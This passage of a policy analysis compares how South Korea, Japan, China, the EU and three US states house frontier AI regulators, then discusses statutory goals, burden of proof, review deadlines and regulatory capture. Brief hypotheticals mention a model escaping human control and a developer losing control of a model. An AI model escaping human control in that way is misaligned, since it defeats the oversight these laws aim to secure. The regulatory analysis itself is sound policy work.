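South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It gives the lead role to the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), which also funds AI research and supports Korean companies building their own large models. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, including by helping data centers and small companies. Developers of the largest models, defined partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, must assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the ministry.

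The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which Larkspur would earn in roughly five minutes.

The National Assembly set that maximum and had the Act take effect a year after publication. The ministry then decided to impose no fines for at least another year, and to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. This is the clearest example in this comparison of a ministry that promotes an industry using its discretion in that industry's favor. It may also have been a sensible way to introduce an unfamiliar law, and a consumer regulator might have done the same.

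Another Korean regulator acted faster. In February 2025, the Personal Information Protection Commission got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot while the company fixed its handling of personal data. Promoting the AI industry was not part of the commission's job. But the commission was applying an established law to a familiar harm, and its target was foreign, so the contrast is only weak evidence that a regulator's mission affects its strictness.

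Japan's AI promotion law, passed in May 2025, is milder still. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet, headed by the prime minister and including every other minister. This suits a technology that affects every ministry, and it lets the prime minister settle disputes between them. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law does not let it fine them or halt a model, so even a safety-minded official could not be strict under it. Japanese regulators can be very strict when a law lets them refuse approval. The country's Nuclear Regulation Authority, for example, kept one utility waiting 12 years for an approval.

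China's lead agency, the Cyberspace Administration, is mainly responsible for controlling what people see online. In April 2023 it published draft rules on generative AI under its own name. The draft required accurate output, gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Seven bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning commission and the ministries of science and industry, issued the final rules in July. They asked companies to improve accuracy rather than guarantee it, removed the three-month deadline, replaced the fines with penalties under existing laws, and exempted models not offered to the public.

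This would be expected if promoting ministries had gained a say over a control agency's draft, but it isn't proof. Companies and academics had also criticized the draft, and China's leaders had their own reasons to want a faster recovery from the pandemic.

Even the softened rules go further in one respect than the European and American laws discussed here. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before its public launch. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. It announces only the services that succeed, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. The agency's mission also affects which harms it looks for, and its assessments concentrate on banned content. A model that dodged political questions but gave useful advice on growing a pathogen might therefore pass more easily than one that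 answered political questions but refused to help with the pathogen.

### Three American states with nearly the same law

California, New York and Illinois are easier to compare because their frontier AI laws are similar. All three use the same thresholds for training compute and revenue. New York's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, and California's law was the model for Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But each state gave the work to a different body, and none chose a department that mainly promotes technology.

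| | Who receives incident reports | That body's main work | Deadline for most incidents | Maximum penalty per violation | Compulsory outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters | 15 days | $1 million | No |
| New York | Department of Financial Services | Banks, insurers and virtual currency | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
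| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general | Disasters, security and radiation safety | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |

In all three states, only the attorney general, who is elected, can sue for these penalties. The attorney general therefore decides how severely to punish violations, and the choice of department mostly affects who reads the reports.

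An earlier version of California's SB 53 had the attorney general both receive incident reports and enforce the law, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final version moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. This may make companies more candid, since the office that reads their reports does not prosecute them, although it can pass the reports on. An emergency office also has staff on call at night, which helps when a model is causing harm. The office can offer both advantages without knowing much about AI, but it would need that knowledge to judge whether a developer's explanation is plausible.

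Almost nothing is public about how the office has used its role since the law took effect in January 2026. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general's annual summaries of employees' reports do not begin until January 2027, according to PolicyRisk.

New York is the clearest case of a government changing the regulator and the rules at the same time. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland-security division, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Before signing the bill in December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature on amendments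 that created a new office in the Department of Financial Services, cut the maximum fines by 90% and dropped the ban on risky releases.

The new law is much weaker than the old one, but the financial department did not cause that, because the governor's deal changed both. State officials said they chose the department for its experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI?* (2025)

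The department's record suggests that it could be fairly strict. Its head told the New York State Assembly that she had tripled the team supervising virtual-currency companies and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. The department has arguably been too strict, since several exchanges, including Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers rather than apply for the virtual-currency license it introduced in 2015. It also has a dual mandate, because New York's Financial Services Law requires its head to foster the growth of the state's financial industry. That duty does not extend to AI developers, so it gives the department little reason to favor them.

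The AI office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, came from an AI security company's top compliance job (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law, according to the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. That is slightly more than Congress gives the federal testing center each year, though New York's money is for computer systems and compliance staff. Developers will later share the office's costs.

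The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. This is a registration rather than a license, because the section gives the office no power to reject a statement when a model seems dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, and Larkspur would earn enough to cover a full year of penalties in under two hours.

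The office's most important power may be its authority to write rules. The Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) explains that the office can use this power to add reporting and publication duties. A strict office could ask for far more evidence than the law now requires, while a lenient one could leave the power unused.

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York will also get technical help from a new center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The department's financial work could also help it share information with other states. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending them confidential AI reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

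EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The federal government could still obstruct the law. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

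Illinois gave the job to its emergency and homeland-security agency. Unlike the other two bodies, it already inspects sources of radiation, so it employs people who assess technical hazards, even if they aren't AI experts. Every three months, developers must send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

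Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to make large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). But the developer still picks the auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The agency receives only a redacted copy of the report, which makes leniency harder to detect.

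Illinois also gives developers time to adjust. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers don't have to publish a safety framework until a year later, according to Crowell & Moring. Grace periods are therefore not unique to ministries that promote the AI industry.

### Whether promoting ministries have been more lenient

In South Korea and Japan, the bodies responsible for AI also promote the industry, and penalties are weak. Legislatures set those penalties, so they may not support the prediction that bodies with a promotional role are lenient. A government that badly wants AI investment is likely to pass a mild law and also to give it to a ministry friendly to the industry, so mild laws and friendly ministries would occur together even if the ministry had no effect. The EU is a useful exception because it gave a demanding law to a department that promotes AI.

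To isolate the ministry's effect, one has to look at what officials did where the law left them a choice:

| | What the law fixed | What officials chose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A year without enforcement; fines of up to 3% of revenue | Talks before formal action; requests for information within four weeks; a broad reading of the law on escaped models |
| South Korean science ministry | A year before the Act began; fines of up to about $20,000 | At least another year without fines; investigations only in exceptional cases |
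| UK institute | No regulatory powers | Published tests that found weaknesses in leading models |
| Japanese headquarters | No fines or halt orders | Guidance only, since the law allows little else |

South Korea's ministry used its discretion leniently. The EU's office was patient before August 2026 and fairly assertive afterward. The British and Japanese bodies had no chance to refuse or fine anyone, so only the first two cases are usable. Because those two differ, they show at most that a promotional mission does not make leniency inevitable.

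We can't conclude much yet from the lack of reported fines. The AI Office had held its powers for only four months by early December 2026, and a careful investigation of a large company usually takes longer than that. Requests for information take a regulator little effort and, as Arab 48 notes, do not establish a violation. The office would show more resolve if it evaluated a model itself or restricted one, because either step would use scarce staff and risk a lawsuit.

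None of these governments has published a refusal of a frontier model on safety grounds, and most have no system for approving models. Counting refusals would also miss products that companies withhold voluntarily. In 2024, Meta kept versions of its Llama models that could process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, mainly of personal data. Strict rules and unclear rules can both lead companies to withhold products, so a ministry that promotes AI and explains its rules well might cause fewer such losses than a safety agency whose rules are unclear.

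South Korea will provide some evidence in 2027, when its ministry has to decide whether to start issuing fines. If the ministry extends the grace period again after companies have had time to prepare, it will be harder to believe that it was only easing in a new law.

The three American states could provide better evidence, because the same companies will answer to all of them. If Larkspur lost control of a model in 2027 and someone was injured, it would have to report the incident to all three. Emergency managers and financial regulators would have much the same facts under very similar laws, so differences in how many questions they asked, or how quickly they called in the attorney general, would be hard to attribute to the statutes. But the public would see little of this, because California and New York exempt incident reports from public disclosure, and New York's first annual report,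 with only anonymized totals, is not due until January 2028.

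## Writing the mission and the default rules into law

After a government has chosen where to house its frontier AI regulator, it can still make the regulator stricter or more lenient through the wording of the statute. Clauses on who has to prove what, and on what happens when a deadline passes, can decide more cases than the regulator's stated purpose, though debate tends to center on the purpose.

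### Single, equal and ranked goals

Suppose officials have three ways to deal with the hole in Larkspur's filter, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The figures are invented.

| Option until the filter is fixed | Benefit lost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | $4 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| Limit it to vetted customers | $2 billion | 0.2% | $2 billion |
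| Leave it on sale | None | 0.5% | $5 billion |

Limiting the model to vetted customers is best for the public because it costs $4 billion in total, while each of the other options costs $5 billion. Whether officials choose it depends on their mission and on the statute. The table below uses the safety board and growth ministry from the approval formula. The board gets credit for only a quarter of the benefit, and the ministry takes the blame for only half the harm.

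| Sample clause | Safety board | Growth ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Single goal: "The regulator shall minimize catastrophic risk from frontier AI models." | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| Equal goals: "The regulator shall reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI models and promote the growth of the AI industry." | Withdraws | Leaves on sale |
| Ranked goals: "The regulator shall keep each model's risk of catastrophe below 0.25%. If several measures would do so, it shall choose the one that least restricts the model's use." | Limits to vetted customers | Limits to vetted customers |

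A mission with safety as its only goal would, if read literally, forbid every model, because none is free of risk. Legislatures therefore usually soften it with a phrase such as "adequate protection", which officials must interpret. A mission with equal goals gives officials the most freedom, and a court would struggle to fault either body for its choice. The ranked clause would lead the two bodies to more similar decisions because it sets a limit and a rule for choosing among the measures that meet it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's revised mission is a looser version of the ranked clause, without a numerical limit.

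Nobody can yet measure a model's risk to a fraction of a percent, which weakens the ranked clause. An official who wanted to leave Larkspur's model on sale could estimate the risk at 0.24% instead of 0.5%. A legislature could make this harder by ranking the goals in words and requiring the regulator to publish in advance which test results count as a failure.

### Aviation: a new mandate and the same checks

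The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a test of how much new wording can achieve on its own. A 1958 law gave it something close to equal goals, telling it to regulate flying in a way that promoted both development and safety, and also to promote civil aviation. In May 1996, a plane belonging to the budget airline ValuJet crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. The FAA had investigated ValuJet 21 times since 1993 while praising it as a success of deregulation, according to a New York bar association report cited by Carmichael, Kutz and Brown, in *FAA “Captured?”*

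Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that the transportation secretary then asked the US Congress to reconsider the mandate. That October, Congress passed a law with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". It removed the word "promoting" and ranked safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce. But the FAA kept its duty to encourage and develop aviation, and still listed it among its main functions in 2002.

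The legislators expected little to change. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *The FAA has always been cozy with the aviation industry* quotes the report in which negotiators from both houses explained the final text. They wrote that the section did not "require any changes to the FAA's current organization or functions" and that they meant it to address a public perception of conflict.

Carmichael and colleagues defend the FAA by citing the accident record. US airlines had three major accidents in both 1982 and 2000, although they flew more than twice as many hours in 2000. Safety improved, but the comparison begins 14 years before the mandate changed, so it doesn't show that the new wording helped.

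The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX show in more detail how the FAA worked under its new mandate. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, flight-control software reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf.

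An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing had checked it properly. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA. In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. The staff also described FAA managers overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favor.

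The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades. A few dozen of its staff could not have done the work of the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees they oversaw, and Congress encouraged more delegation in 2012 and again in 2018, weeks before the first crash. Delegation was therefore not a leftover from the agency's old mandate. Congress had ranked safety first in one law, then passed others that moved the agency's daily work in the opposite direction. After the crashes, it left the FAA's statutory purposes largely unchanged but tightened the checks on delegation. A law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and restricts delegation of new safety-critical features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions behind them.

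A frontier AI statute could repeat the mistake of 1996 by putting safety first in its opening section but letting developers' own staff, or assessors the developers choose, decide what to tell the regulator. Renaming an agency, as happened with both the American and British testing institutes, changes even less.

### Britain's secondary objective

British financial regulation is a test of the opposite change, because Parliament gave a growth goal to regulators that already had protective ones. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) keeps banks and insurers sound. Since 2023, both have also had a secondary objective of helping Britain's economy compete internationally and grow over the medium to long term.

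The FCA's *Our secondary objective* explains how the drafting limits this objective. The objective ranks below the primary objectives, and the FCA has to advance it only as far as reasonably possible and in line with international standards. It covers rules, guidance and general policies, but not decisions to authorize, supervise or punish a particular firm. A bank facing a fine therefore cannot argue that the fine would hurt growth.

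The regulators have since made many changes. In a June 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee, Woods (2026), the PRA's outgoing head, reported that the average time to decide on a bank's choice of senior manager had fallen from 62 days to 28 in about a year. Cuts to reporting requirements should save banks about £26 million a year. More than 65 of roughly 80 eligible small lenders had chosen a simpler set of rules. Both regulators were also letting individual lenders exceed a 15% cap on the share of their mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. In its letter, the FCA cited changes to stock-market listings and to ordinary investors' access to corporate bonds, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026).

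It is uncertain how much of this came from the objective. The PRA first proposed simpler rules for small lenders in 2021, two years before it had the objective. Ministers and the Lords committee were also pressing both regulators to support growth, and the letters are the regulators' own account of how well they responded. The best-known relaxation came from a separate committee at the Bank of England, which has an older duty to support the government's economic policy. That committee cut the benchmark for banks' capital by one percentage point, to 13% of their risk-weighted assets. Woods described overall capital levels as broadly stable since 2019.

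The record suggests that a secondary goal can make a regulator faster and cheaper to deal with before it much affects the main safety margin. It is too early to know whether the changes will contribute to a bank failure. The British objective also came with regular reporting, so officials had to show what they had done about it, whereas the FAA's negotiators had announced that nothing needed to change.

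The British distinction between general policies and individual decisions would be useful for frontier AI, but harder to draw. Britain has hundreds of banks, so a rule for all of them rarely singles one out. A rule for the most capable AI models might apply to five companies, and the regulator could choose a threshold that exempts one of them without naming it. The statute could address this by excluding the growth objective from decisions about thresholds as well as from halt orders.

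### Who has to prove what

As with Larkspur's filter, the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the law sets a 1% limit on the chance of catastrophe, and careful tests of a model put the chance between 0.4% and 1.6%. Neither a developer that had to prove the model safe nor a regulator that had to prove it dangerous could do so.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced. A developer has the model, the training records and most of the people who understand them. If it has to prove the model is safe, it has a reason to run more tests until the range narrows to, say, 0.5% to 0.9%. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer gains nothing from a test that might help the regulator's case. So a legislature that puts the burden on the regulator should at least give it the power to order tests and read the results.

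Placing the burden of proof on developers causes a problem where no accepted test exists. Nobody can yet show convincingly that a model will never escape human control, so a developer required to prove it would fail however safe its model was. A statute can avoid this by listing the experiments that count as sufficient proof and requiring the regulator to update the list. It can also divide the burden, so that the developer must show that it has passed the listed tests and the regulator must justify any refusal on other grounds.

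### What happens if the review is unfinished

A default rule determines what happens when nobody has reached a decision. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, would eventually require CAISI testing of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If it missed a legal deadline, whose length the proposal does not specify, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

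In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology named after OpenAI's document, Khan (2026) calls this the crux of the proposal. The testing requirement would be weakest when the center was most overloaded. She suggests matching the center's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

OpenAI answers part of this by saying that testing would become compulsory only once the center had enough staff and expertise, and that developers could use other testers at the same time. Khan also acknowledges that the design has a legitimate aim, to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. But she replies that the remaining safeguards, publicity and liability for severe harm, cannot undo a catastrophe.

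Under OpenAI's default, a missed deadline could deprive the public of a warning. The center could not block a model even if it finished its review on time, but developers would have to publish its findings and explain their response. An unfinished review might have no findings to publish. A developer that expected a bad report would therefore benefit from delay, which it could cause by answering the center's questions slowly or submitting its model when the testers were busy.

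The same default would matter more in a law with binding reviews. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, for example, the National Security Agency's recommendations generally bind the developer only if the agency finishes in time. Anthropic's rival framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would, according to Khan, let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail testing. But a power to block releases does little good if it expires before the testers know whether to use it.

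### How deadlines affected drug approvals

Deadlines can make a regulator more lenient even when missing one does not lead to approval. One example is the FDA's review targets, which came with drug companies' fees in 1992. Under the targets in force in 2008, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They first showed that approvals had bunched in the weeks before the deadlines ever since the deadlines took effect. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting how many later had serious safety problems, such as withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the FDA's most prominent.

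Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA officials disputed the data and could not reproduce the numbers, and that one of them, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter then admitted to omitting four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. He published his raw data and a revised analysis, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

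| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Number in revised analysis | Safety problems, first published | Safety problems, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| At other times | 226 | 3% | 5% |

After the corrections, drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems at three times the rate of the rest, down from almost five times. The gap of ten percentage points would still rarely arise by chance alone, but it is small in absolute terms. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 13 had serious problems, and about four would have if they had been as safe as the rest.

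Drugs could not be randomly assigned to deadlines, so harder cases might have taken longer to review. The comparison group somewhat weakens that explanation because it also includes drugs approved after their deadlines, many of which were presumably hard cases too. Rushed decisions remain a plausible explanation, but the dispute over which drugs belonged in which group makes the exact figures unreliable.

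### Twelve evaluators and a 30-day limit

A review deadline of weeks could make approval of frontier AI models automatic under a strict law, without anyone deciding to be lenient. Suppose a testing center has 12 evaluators, and a full review takes a team of four six weeks, or 24 person-weeks. The law gives the center 30 days, after which the developer may release the model. Suppose also, optimistically, that doubling a team halves the time it needs.

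| Models submitted together | Evaluators per model | Time to finish | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 days | Reviewed |
| 2 | 6 | 28 days | Both reviewed |
| 3 | 4 | 42 days | None reviewed; all may go on sale |
| 5 | 2.4 | 70 days | None reviewed; all may go on sale |

If three models are released at once, the center can't review them all by the deadline. Putting everyone on one model at a time would let it finish two reviews by day 28 and leave only the rest unexamined. But if some tests have to run one after another, so that a review takes at least six weeks however many people help, the center would miss the deadline for even a single model.

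This problem would not show up in an annual budget. If five developers, roughly the number Khan counts at the frontier, each submitted three models a year, the center would need 360 person-weeks. Twelve people working 46 weeks each would supply 552, which looks like more than enough. But the center would need 28 evaluators to review five models at once within 30 days, and many of them would have little to do in quieter months. Since competing developers often release models close together, the legislature should fund enough staff for the center's busiest month or let it borrow testers from the national laboratories.

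A 30-day extension would only partly help. In 60 days, the original 12 evaluators could finish four reviews, but the fifth model would still go on sale unexamined. Any extension has to end with either permission or a further hold, so the drafters still have to choose between them.

### Choosing the default

The better default depends on how many models are dangerous and how long reviews take. The hypothetical model described earlier had a one-in-four chance of being dangerous, and three months of tests were worth the $1 billion cost of delay. If each further three months also costs $1 billion, holding the model is better unless the review takes more than about 16 months.

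But if only one model in 20 is dangerous, that limit falls to about two and a half months. It would be even shorter if a model lost most of its value once rivals released better ones. A law that held every model indefinitely could therefore do more harm than one that released them all, even if the tests were accurate.

These figures assume that nobody can withdraw a model after release, which is true only of models that people can download. A default rule could treat those more strictly than models that run on their developers' servers:

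"The regulator shall finish its review within 30 days of receiving a complete submission. It may extend the review once, by 30 days, if it publishes its reasons. If the review is still unfinished, the developer may offer the model to vetted customers from its own servers, but may not release it for download until the review ends."

The phrase "complete submission" stops a developer from using up the review period by withholding records. The requirement to publish reasons lets the legislators who set the center's budget see delays. Under this clause, the developer of a downloadable model could still face an endless review, so the statute would also need to let that developer ask a court to set a final date.

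## Guarding against capture by industry and by politicians

Even a carefully drafted statute leaves officials some discretion. Under the default rule proposed above, the regulator's staff would have to decide whether Larkspur's submission was complete and which of its customers counted as vetted. Larkspur would have a strong reason to influence those decisions, and so might the White House.

### How an industry gains influence

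The classic theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". As Engstrom (2013) explains, the theory depends on each company having much more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing rule would cost five AI developers $100 million a year each and save the public $1 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks. The benefit would be twice the cost, but only about $3 a year per American. Each developer would be willing to spend $10 million to defeat the rule, and few people would write to Congress to defend it.

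A regulator also depends on the industry for information. In 1991, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled an agency that sometimes learns something about a company that the legislature doesn't know. If the discovery would cost the company money, the company has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reports, or by writing rules that give the company less to gain from secrecy. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different problem, in which companies submit more technical material than officials and outside groups can work through. Larkspur could leave out the test that revealed the hole in its filter, or bury it in 4,000 pages of results.

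Companies can gain influence without hiding anything. Officials who hope to work for a developer may avoid offending it, and others come to share its outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak calls the second process cultural capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe it as officials being so persuaded by an industry's worldview that they think helping the industry best serves the public. It is hard to detect because the officials sincerely believe they are doing their jobs.

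### What counts as proof

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that observers often call a regulator captured on thin evidence. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to favor the railroads, but scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

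Carpenter and Moss ask an accuser to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated in a way that others could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward what the industry wanted
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China shows how hard this standard is to meet. Nvidia's lobbying is good evidence of deliberate action, and the policy did shift in the company's favor. But officials could argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so anyone alleging capture would first have to show that the sales harm the public. The president may also have wanted the sales for his own reasons.

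A looser test would count an agency as captured whenever it keeps adopting what companies propose. That would catch more real cases, but it would also wrongly flag honest agencies. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which protected existing stations from new competitors. The historian David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of capture, since listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, though scholars have long treated it as a classic case.

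Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a set of AI rules prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $4 billion, for a net benefit of $6 billion. If industry influence wastes $3 billion of that, the rules still leave the public $3 billion better off, which Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. If influence wastes $7 billion, the rules do more harm than good, which they call strong capture. Only strong capture justifies abolishing the rules or replacing the agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare.

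### The evidence on AI

The most direct evidence comes from people who watch AI companies lobby. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked which channels of influence mattered most in US policy on general-purpose AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
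|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, through funding and access to computing | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about excessive ones. Interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so anyone alleging capture would struggle to meet even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before any such regulation was in force, so they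 are weak evidence of how companies treat a working regulator.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, instead searched 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They counted 249 instances that matched 27 patterns of corporate influence. The most common patterns included the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which the study counts whether or not it is true. The study is better evidence that companies try to influence regulation than that they succeed.

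In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested one channel more systematically, the public comments that US agencies invite on proposed rules. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. After removing short comments and near-duplicates, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

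At equal length, comments from trade associations had about 1.7 times as many citations as those from individual companies, and comments from universities had 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. This is evidence against the idea that companies were flooding agencies with technical material, since their comments would then have cited the most sources. About half of the companies' comments cited the company's own work, but that share was not reliably different from other groups'. Of the 779 organizations in this part of the study, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten companies and nine universities.

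The study weakens the case that companies overwhelm agencies through public comments, but it can't detect whether companies withhold what they know. A company that can get a private meeting also has less need to comment publicly. Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether the comments changed any rules. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

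Companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by the advocacy group Public Citizen that the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023 and that industry hired 85% of them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects too, reported more than $26 million.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. That is more than 12 times what Congress gives the federal testing center each year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The industry therefore has the means and intent to influence its regulator,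 but its members disagree on what they want.

### When large developers want strict rules

Stigler worried less about weak rules than about strict ones that protect established companies from competition. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this argument to AI and predicts that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 2.5% of Larkspur's annual revenue but half the revenue of a challenger with $100 million. Revenue thresholds exempt the smallest companies, but a growing challenger would face the full cost as soon as it crossed the threshold.

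The use of regulation to limit competition came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews. In one, an economist dismissed the concern because training a leading model can cost a billion dollars, so regulation adds little to the existing barriers. A former congressional staffer gave a more plausible version of the concern, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would cost them almost nothing and force their rivals to catch up.

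Moss and Carpenter think pressure to weaken rules is now probably more common than pressure to build barriers to entry, especially in health, safety and environmental regulation. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how companies can also use the fear of capture to argue against being regulated at all. A legislature can guard against both by asking what each requirement does for safety. For example, testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon reduces a danger even if it also burdens newcomers, while requiring every developer to have a five-year safety record would mainly keep newcomers out.

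Pressure for strict rules can come from outside the industry too. Carpenter and Moss note that unions or activists may value safety more than the public does and steer a regulator accordingly. Ball makes a similar point about a central AI regulator, noting that AI threatens established groups outside the AI industry. A professional association whose members feared losing work to AI might find it easier to ask for more safety testing than for protection from competition.

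### Pressure from politicians

Political control is a separate source of bias from industry capture. An industry usually wants its regulator to be lenient, or strict in ways that suit its largest members. A president may want the regulator to be strict with one developer and lenient with another, for reasons unrelated to either company's models. According to Moss and Carpenter, one study found both kinds of pressure in mine safety. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer examined how the Mine Safety and Health Administration responded to accidents, and found that political appointees affected enforcement in addition to the industry's influence.

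Cutting a regulator off from industry can leave it more exposed to the president. An agency that gets all its money, staff and information from the government has few outside allies when the White House wants to end an investigation. The federal testing center is in roughly this position. It had to stop publishing its assessments, and its officials reportedly answer informally to the White House.

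A regulator may be harder to capture if it has many outside relationships than if it has none. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public-health agencies, including the FDA, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, and found the health agencies more independent of the industries they regulate. He attributed this partly to their scientific expertise and their alliances with a broad range of groups. An AI regulator could build similar ties with hospitals, banks, universities and security researchers, who would notice if it started ignoring evidence.

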